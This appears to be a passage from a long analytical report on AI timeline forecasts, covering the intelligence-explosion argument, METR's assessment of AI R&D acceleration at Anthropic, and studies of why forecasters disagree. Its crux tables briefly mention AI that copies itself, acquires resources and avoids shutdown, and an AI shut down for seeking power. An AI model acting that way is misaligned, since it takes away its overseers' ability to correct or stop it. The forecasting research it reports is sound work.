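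Success at open-ended work that developers had not trained for would be the strongest evidence against the sceptics. For example, researchers could secretly collect projects from occupations that no benchmark covers and give them to a model that had already been released. If the model met professional standards on nearly all of them, and learned an unfamiliar job over several months as well as a new employee does, sceptics would struggle to argue that the methods used to build it work only where answers can be checked.

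Each sceptic has also made a more specific claim that could be proved wrong. LeCun would be wrong if a system trained mainly on text could plan well in the physical world without a separate world model. Marcus would be wrong if a neural network became reliable in unfamiliar cases without symbolic tools, but an agent that relies on such tools can't settle whether he is right. Chollet has set the clearest condition, because researchers can keep trying to devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and measure how long each one stays hard for AI.

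## Whether AI will speed up AI research

Forecasts that predict the earliest dates mostly depend on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve AI much faster than people could. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts his reasoning that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines, which could design better ones still. People now often call this recursive self-improvement.

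Good imagined a machine that was better than people at everything. The current version of the argument needs only one that is good at AI research. It has four premises:

1. AI will become able to do the research that improves AI.
2. More research labour will make AI improve faster.
3. Further improvements will not become so hard to find that this cancels the gain.
4. Limited compute and slow experiments will not hold the research back.

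Someone who accepts only the first two can still expect AI to speed up research, but has no reason to expect the speed-up to keep growing.

### Whether AI can do the research

Patel supports the first premise by comparing AI research to mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve school competition problems, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel thinks AI research suits models even better. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, and proving conjectures gives them only part of that understanding. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new training method works, and they can find out by trying it.

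Many advances in AI have also combined existing ideas. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on a mechanism called attention. Researchers had found attention useful before the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks they could have invented the design two years sooner. An AI system that can draw on the whole literature and test combinations continuously might find many such ideas.

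AI companies already delegate much of their research to AI. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top 10% of researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, but not how much it helps.

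Naam (2026) argues in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that real research is much harder than the benchmarks suggest. According to Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, one of Naam's main points is that OpenAI's own data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process.

Another objection is that AI research is not really checkable. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) presents the critic Cindy Wu's argument that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, but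 it also worked for images.

This answers only part of the objection. Prediction error is easy to measure, but researchers can learn little from a small drop in it about which abilities a model has gained. A method that works in a small test can also fail in a full training run, and companies can afford few full runs.

Wu also objects that someone has to produce the data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training texts and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without being experts in the subject. That supports Patel for the first stage of training, but teaching a model to do an architect's job might still require architects.

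Patel accepts that current AI is worse than people at most jobs. He claims that AI that excelled in the narrow field of AI research would soon produce AI with general ability, by compressing the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year.

### How much faster the research would go

Research as a whole may speed up much less than the parts that AI does, just as software releases rose much less than coding activity. If a share *a* of the work, measured by the time it used to take, now runs *s* times as fast, then:

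total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *a*) + *a* ÷ *s*)

Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, and AI now does half of that work 100 times as fast. Those 50 days shrink to half a day but the other 50 remain, so the project takes 50.5 days, which is only about twice as fast. If AI instead does 90 days of the work 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instant |
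|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, the share of research it does, *a*, matters more than its speed. If AI works 100 times as fast as people, raising its share from 90% to 99% makes research about five times faster, while making AI instant but leaving its share at 90% adds little. The share is also easy to overestimate. Salvaggio reports Anthropic's claim in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged, but coding is only one part of research, so *a* could be much lower than 80%.

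The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they may do more of whatever AI speeds up. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). For work that can shift in this way, economists often use a different formula, in which the total speed-up is *s*^*a*. With *s* at 100, a share *a* of 50% gives a speed-up of 10 instead of 2, and a share of 90% gives 63 instead of 9.

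Neither formula is right for all research. Running many quick tests can partly make up for thinking less carefully about each one, which favours the second formula. But no number of quick tests can replace the final training run, which favours the first. Two forecasters who agree about what AI can do may therefore differ fivefold in how much they expect it to speed up research.

Running more copies of an AI is also less useful than running it faster. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) argues against the idea that running many agents in parallel brings dramatic gains. Cotra agrees that ten people don't do ten times as much valuable work in an hour as one person. But AI would add speed as well as numbers. Smith quotes Patel's estimate that today's systems already work at about ten times human speed.

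### Whether improvements get too hard to find

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time AI becomes twice as efficient, the company can do twice as much research on the same chips. Whether progress speeds up then depends on how much more work each doubling takes than the one before. In this invented example, the first doubling takes 12 months:

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
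|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Three times as much | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 41 months |

In the second row, progress accelerates even though ideas get harder to find. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if the work required at least doubles each time.

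Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose argument Smith summarizes, find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also fit an economic model and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. A rising cost alone is consistent with every row of the table except the first, so their conclusion depends on how steeply the cost rises.

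Naam goes further, claiming that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. On a simple reading, one unit of improvement now leads to between 0.1 and 0.2 units of further improvement. Each later round is smaller still, and the total, including the original unit, is between 1.11 and 1.25 units. AI would help improve itself, but the effect would soon fade. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the estimate.

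Even if the feedback loop is strong, each cycle takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can reach infinity on a definite date only if the time per cycle rapidly approaches zero. In the first two rows of the table, doublings must eventually take hours and then seconds, but a company still has to train and test each new model. If that always takes three months, growth can't reach infinity on any date, but it could still be enormous. If successive three-month cycles made AI 2, 4, 8 and 16 times better, it would be 1,024 times better after a year. An argument against infinite growth therefore does little to rule out superintelligence in 2028.

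### Whether compute and experiments hold research back

A thousand AI systems with good research ideas must still train models to find out which ideas work, and they share the same chips. Running these systems also uses chips that the company could have used for experiments.

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence is too weak to consider a "software-only singularity" likely soon (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel 2026). In this scenario, AI learns to use a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data so much more efficiently that each advance speeds up the next, and this continues for many orders of magnitude. Ten years of progress might then take six months.

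The best reply is that better researchers get more from each experiment. They choose more promising ideas, find bugs before a run starts and end failing runs early. Kokotajlo also expects that as progress accelerates, limitations such as AI's need for huge amounts of data will quickly disappear. But this assumes that the acceleration has already begun, so it leaves open whether the need for data could prevent the acceleration from starting.

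*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The finding is evidence against an immediate limit, but it is weaker evidence about later years, because something that hardly slows research today could become its main limit once AI speeds up the rest. For example, if AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast, the remaining 10% takes up 92% of the time.

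### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside examination of whether AI is speeding up an AI company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but, Brinsa notes, neither asked for nor received access to the models.

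Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
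| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5–2.8 |
| Other reasonable analyses of the scores | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers possible errors in each model's score but not the choice of models to include. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

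METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The results also come from tasks with clear answers, and METR warns that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

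It is harder to tell how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thinks that other factors played a large part in late 2025 but that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration now, perhaps about 80%, though this judgement is substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

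Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of progress in training methods and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

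Salvaggio points to METR's close ties to the industry and to the timing, two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". This was a lower figure than METR gave, which weighs against the worry that Anthropic wanted to impress investors with rapid progress. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from a leading indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

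The report also weakens one of Naam's arguments. In September, Naam saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating, and Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support that view, apart from a single jump. But the unreleased models' scores make a lasting acceleration look more likely.

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, Cotra argues, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more. Her calculation has three steps:

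- Capability depends on both training compute and better methods. Compute is not growing faster than before, so progress in methods must have sped up by more than the total. If methods used to provide half of all progress, they must now advance three times as fast, because half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. If they provided two thirds, they need to advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
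- Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments have not sped up, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or between 4 and 9.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, the speed-up in labour may need to be about 10.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12, which fits surprisingly well. But METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and the second step relies on the more optimistic of the two formulas for research speed. If half of research time used to go to waiting for experiments and that wait could not shrink, even instant labour would only double the pace of new methods.

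### The AI Futures Project's revision

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Lifland and colleagues estimated that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR's two estimates, that the pace has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, imply a similar 1.8-fold speed-up from AI alone.

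They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with software for each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
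| Use a simple model by Davidson that assumes a software-only explosion | During 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only results with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

A serious weakness of the last method is that the remaining results rely on assumptions the forecasters thought unlikely, since the group's August forecasts had given such a large speed-up very little chance. If the model was wrong for some other reason, its fastest results could be misleading too. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, to match how recently the acceleration began, makes the forecast date later.

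The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and it had not worked out why its model had failed. The methods are also not independent, since several rely on data from Anthropic.

The group assumed *no substantial deliberate slowdown* when it forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Suppose someone puts the chance of this happening at 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%, so that person should think it slightly less likely than not. The assumption is especially important because the group published the forecast partly to persuade companies to slow down. If they did, and no such researcher appeared by the end of 2027, that would not show that the forecast was wrong.

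### How medians magnify the disagreement

On 27 November, Patel published a conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil. They agreed on a good deal, but their main disagreement was about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel puts Erdil's estimate at about 20% and Kokotajlo's at more than 50%. In the conversation, Erdil gives 10–20% for the next three years.

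Both numbers could come from fairly similar views of the argument. If someone thinks each of the four premises has a 67% chance of holding in time, given the ones before it, there is a 20% chance that all four hold. Raising the chance for each premise to 86% makes the combined chance 55%. Two people can therefore think every premise is more likely than not and still disagree about whether to expect an explosion.

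Their dates are much further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. (Erdil's median in 2023 was 40 years away, so he too has moved a long way.)

A simple example shows how a moderate difference in probability can become a large difference in dates. It is not either man's model. Suppose advanced AI can arrive in only two ways. With probability *p*, an early explosion produces it in 2027 or 2028, with all dates in those two years equally likely. Otherwise, it arrives between 2030 and 2060, again with all dates equally likely.

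If *p* is 0.55, the early explosion alone takes the total probability past 50%. The median comes 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or 91%, of the way through the two years, in late 2028. If *p* is 0.2, another 30 percentage points must come from the later path. Its 80 points are spread over 30 years, so the median comes 30 ÷ 80 of the way through that period, about 11 years after the start of 2030.

| Chance of an early explosion | Median arrival |
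|---|---|
| 10% | 2043 |
| 20% | 2041 |
| 40% | 2035 |
| 45% | 2032 |
| 55% | Late 2028 |
| 70% | Mid-2028 |

Raising *p* from 20% to 55% moves the median by more than 12 years, but raising it from 55% to 70% moves it by only about five months. The first shift is larger because the later path adds less than three percentage points a year, so the median must move a long way to offset a small change in *p*.

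Comparing probabilities gives a better idea of how much the two imaginary forecasters disagree. They differ by 35 percentage points on whether advanced AI will arrive before 2029, and by about 18 points on whether it will arrive before 2045 (60% versus about 78%).

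## Who the forecasters are and why discussion has not settled the matter

Kokotajlo and Erdil were already debating AI timelines in 2023, and they still disagree. People often explain such disputes by who the forecasters are. Insiders have seen models that outsiders haven't, executives and critics both benefit from promoting their views, certain kinds of people enter the field, and forecasters copy one another. Each explanation implies who should disagree with whom, and each accounts for some of the spread in forecasts.

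### Private information

AI companies test models before releasing them, so they have information that outsiders lack. If this private information caused the disagreement, people with the same access should agree, and outsiders' forecasts should move towards theirs once the information became public.

Forecasters outside the AI companies sometimes revise their forecasts. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier after METR's assessment of Anthropic, which drew on scores for unreleased models. 80,000 Hours guesses that progress will take longer than company heads expect, but perhaps only a few years longer, because company heads can see which systems are coming next.

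But outsiders know that companies have unreleased models. If those models are usually six months ahead of the public ones, outsiders can adjust by extending the trend six months. Insiders then have an advantage only when an unreleased model is surprisingly good or bad, and only until it is released. Private information could therefore explain a disagreement that starts suddenly and ends within a year or so, but not one that has lasted since before ChatGPT.

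People with similar access also disagree. Anthropic's staff could not agree on how much of the company's recent speed-up came from AI. Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, forecasts much later dates than Kokotajlo, who works outside the large AI companies.

### Money and reputation

If incentives caused the disagreement, forecasts should follow the forecasters' interests, and paying people for accuracy should bring them closer together.

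The early dates from company heads fit the first prediction, since a company that seems close to AGI can raise more money. Each side accuses the other of bad motives. Fisher and Severini quote Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI, who divides those who warn about it into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists". The second group includes company heads who would profit from rules that keep out competitors. Andreessen has an interest too, because such rules could hurt the companies he invests in. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace optimism about AI to a political ideology.

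Critics of language models also have incentives. LeCun's new company will attract investors more easily if they believe that language models are a dead end. Marcus has defended much the same thesis since 2001, and Narayanan and Kapoor are best known for arguing that AI is a normal technology, so changing their minds would hurt all three men's reputations. Organizations that warn about AI, by contrast, can raise more money if people think the danger is close.

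Asking whether a forecaster's opinion came before their interest in it is a better test than asking who benefits. LeCun published his case for world models in 2022, while he worked at Meta, which was developing language models itself, so the company he later founded can't have caused that opinion. An executive who founded an AI company because they expected AGI soon passes the same test. In both cases, the interest may still make the opinion harder to give up.

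Forecasters disagree even when they have little to gain from any particular answer, so incentives don't fully explain the disagreement. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey gave dates ranging from the next few years to hundreds of years away, according to 80,000 Hours. In their 2012 study of past predictions, Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people's hope of living to see AI influenced their forecasts, and found no sign that people predicted AI would arrive just before the end of their own expected lives. When the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded forecasters for accuracy in 2022, experts and superforecasters still disagreed.

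### Who enters the field and who answers

People who expect AI to matter a great deal are more likely to study it, join an AI company or answer a survey about it. If this selection caused the disagreement, groups of forecasters recruited in different ways should forecast different dates.

When AI Impacts sorted forecasters by occupation, people who worked specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. This fits selection, although it would also fit AGI researchers knowing more. Armstrong and Sotala had earlier compared 95 dated predictions and concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, which would suggest that experts had no special knowledge. AI Impacts found that this conclusion came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

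Groups of superforecasters show a similar difference. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI", a system that passes four tests much like Metaculus's. Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who follow AI closely, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050. A straight line between those points gives a median of about 2042. 80,000 Hours lists both groups as using the same definition, but Samotsvety defined AGI by a single demanding Turing test, so some of the 18-year gap may come from the difference in definitions.

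Selection can also distort a survey without anyone noticing. Suppose that 30% of researchers expect AGI soon, and a quarter of them answer a questionnaire, while only about 11% of the others do. The overall response rate is then 15%, the same as in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but half of the answers come from people who expect AGI soon. (The other numbers are invented, and nothing shows that the real survey had a bias this large.)

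But selection can't easily explain changes over time. 80,000 Hours found that all five kinds of forecaster it reviewed had moved their forecast dates earlier in recent years, including groups that recruit in very different ways. Selection also doesn't show which group is wrong. Doctors who specialize in a disease, for example, probably take it more seriously than other doctors do, and they may be right to.

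### Copying

Forecasters read each other's forecasts. If they copy them, dates should cluster and move together, and a large group will contain fewer independent opinions than it seems to. For *n* forecasters who are equally accurate, a standard formula gives:

equivalent number of independent forecasters = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

Here *c* is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. If *c* is 0.3, averaging 100 forecasters is only as good as averaging 3.3 independent ones, and adding another 900 hardly helps.

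There is direct evidence of some copying. Hadshar lists the arguments that tournament teams gave for early dates, and several concern other people's opinions. Teams noted that other forecasts had recently moved earlier and that people who had thought about the question for a long time tended to expect AI sooner. They cited Cotra's 2020 model and forecasts by Karnofsky.

Over the tournament, the standard deviation of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, as it would if forecasters copied, but the AI experts' rose by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two people could have caused the rise. A narrower spread doesn't prove copying either, because good arguments can also bring forecasts closer together.

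If everyone copied everyone else, the two groups should have moved towards each other. We can explain a lasting gap only by assuming that people mostly copy those they already trust.

### Why rational people should agree

A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann suggests that honest discussion should remove disagreement completely. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states it roughly as follows: if rational people start with the same prior, and their posteriors (the probabilities they hold after seeing their evidence) are common knowledge, then their posteriors must be identical. "Common knowledge" means that everyone knows the posteriors, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Everyone's rationality must be common knowledge too.

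Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a 50% chance of AGI by 2040. Each then privately sees one piece of evidence. Ana's is three times as likely if AGI arrives by then, so she moves to 75%. Ben's is three times as likely if it doesn't, so he moves to 25%. When Ana announces 75%, Ben can work out how strong her evidence must have been, even if she never describes it. The two pieces cancel out, so he moves to 50%, and she does the same when she hears his number.

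Real forecasters don't meet these conditions:

- *They have different priors.* Suppose that Ana had started at 50% and Ben at 10%, and that both then saw the same evidence, four times as likely if AGI is coming. She would move to 80% and he would move to 31%, and they would have no more evidence to share. Davidson's range for the difficulty of AGI, from 1/1,000 to 1/100, shows how far apart reasonable starting points can be.
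- *They interpret evidence differently.* Aumann's common prior also covers what each possible observation would mean. People who disagree about whether success in mathematics is a sign of general ability don't share a prior in this sense.
- *Their posteriors are not common knowledge.* Many public forecasts give no probability or don't define AGI, and listeners may doubt that an executive's statement is an honest estimate.
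- *They doubt each other's rationality.* If Ben thinks Ana works among people who exaggerate, he will learn little from her 75%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* calls identical priors the theorem's most doubtful assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't show that one side in a lasting dispute must be irrational.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested how much discussion achieves. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the call for volunteers, asked for explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction.

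The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could win prizes for good explanations as well as for good forecasts.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn more the better they predict what other skilled forecasters will say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) presents this as a way to reward judgement on questions with no early answer. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, everyone's best strategy is to look for it too. But a forecaster who thinks an event has a 10% chance and expects the others to say 1% does best by predicting 1%, so the method can also reward guessing the conventional opinion.

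*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. The table combines Hadshar's figures for AI's abilities with risk figures from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues). Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence.

| Forecast (median) | Superforecasters | AI experts |
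|---|---|---|
| Arrival of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom agrees that AGI exists, by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| The same, by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| The same, by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups give fairly similar chances that AGI will exist by the end of the century, but the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by then is eight times the other group's. Their disagreement about capability is mostly about timing, while their disagreement about risk is also about what AGI will do once it exists.

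Some participants' opinions were too unstable for others to learn much from them. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. Since the longer period includes the shorter one, each person's forecast for 2100 should have been at least as high as their forecast for 2070. If all 78 people who answered had followed this rule, the median would not have fallen, so some of them must have contradicted themselves.

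Participants also complained about the discussion. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met, though he met only some of the 169 participants. Another participant said that team discussion declined as the months passed. Past accuracy gave no reason to defer to either group, since Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that the two groups had done about equally well on near-term questions.

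### Opponents working together

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with fewer people and only one subject. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between them isn't typical of forecasters in general.

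The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They debated online, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side where they had to summarize each other's views. Both sides did this well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from persuasion. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI.

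Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would change their forecasts when answered. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much each answer should be expected to narrow the gap between a worried person and a sceptic. In one pair, Yael gave a 22.9% chance of catastrophe and Blake 0.2%. (These are aliases.) The crux was whether evaluators such as METR would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If they did, the gap would grow from 22.7 to about 30.3 percentage points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If they didn't, it would shrink to 19.2. Their combined estimate of the chance of such a finding was 22%, so the expected gap is:

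0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

That is about 5% less than before. The published figures in the next table use a logarithmic measure of disagreement. Each is the median over all 121 pairings of one worried person with one sceptic. All but one of the questions concern events by 2030.

| Crux | Expected effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 5.4% smaller |
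| Progress in robotics | 2.8% smaller |
| War between major powers | 2.1% smaller |
| A developer shuts down a costly AI because it sought power | 2.0% smaller |
| AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 1.6% smaller |
| The compute needed for a top result falls 100-fold within a month | 1.4% smaller |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0.1% smaller |
| AI writes academic reviews and popular apps alone | No change |
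| Progress in coding | 1.0% larger |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 1.6% larger |
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI safe | 2.0% larger |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 5.3% larger |
| Leading safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 10.3% larger |

These percentages can't be added together, because the events are related and participants were not asked about combinations of them. A crux widens the expected gap if its more likely answer would push the two sides further apart. For example, most people thought the safety researchers would probably not halve their estimates. If they didn't, the worried group would become somewhat more worried, while most sceptics would not react.

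The effects are so small partly because a person's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Forecasts of AGI usually lie in the middle of the range, where evidence can move people much further. The low figures for these cruxes therefore don't show that evidence would do as little to settle disputes about capability.

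The two groups' forecasts of capability were often close:

| Event | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Coding milestone, by 2030 | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems, by 2030 | 10% | 20% |
| AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself, by 2030 | 10% | 2% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| AI surpasses human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains, by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
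| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The sceptics thought AI was more likely to solve new mathematical problems than the worried group did, but were much more doubtful that it would build AI or transform the economy. They gave several reasons why their date was as late as 2450 when they saw a 90% chance of very capable AI by 2100. They expected a "long tail" of important tasks to need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and thought physical skills would take longer than cognitive ones. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with the worried group's 4%.

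Participants also disagreed about what the same event would mean. Ten of the 22 would think catastrophe more likely if growth exceeded 15% in some year, eight would think it less likely and four would not change their forecasts. Some saw such growth as evidence of dangerous AI, and others as evidence that people had learned to control it. Aumann's theorem assumes that people do not differ in this way.

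Each group said it would learn most from its own peers changing their minds. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether the typical superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more by 2030. For the worried group, it was whether at least three of five named safety researchers, including Christiano, would halve their estimates. People might just be copying their peers, but Rosenberg and colleagues think they would more likely treat a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. Either way, an argument from the other side counts for less than the same argument from a colleague.

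The groups also differed in how they judged arguments. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group gave those arguments more weight and often started from the observation that more intelligent species have driven others extinct. The groups may also have differed in personality. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) notes that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, so they may have been more conscientious.

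Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't reliably change minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

### A pilot on faster AI progress

A small study published by METR in August 2025 came closer to testing disagreement about capability. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast. For the answer to be yes, effective compute had to grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

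The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, which reduced the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5, or by about 80%. The best crux in the collaboration on risk reduced the gap by about 5%. The measures differ, since METR's figure is conditional on a particular result and the other is an average over both possible answers, but the contrast is still large.

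Nearly all the movement came from the superforecasters, possibly because the experts already expected AI to reach this level and the superforecasters did not. The following example uses invented figures, except for METR's medians. Suppose an expert thinks AI is 90% likely to reach this level, and puts the chance of acceleration at 20.5% if it does and 15.5% if it does not. The overall chance is then 20%. Suppose a superforecaster thinks AI is only 40% likely to reach it, and puts the chance of acceleration at 18% if it does and 1.3% if it does not. The overall chance is then 8%. These two people would disagree mostly about what AI will soon be able to do, and testing AI on such projects could settle that.

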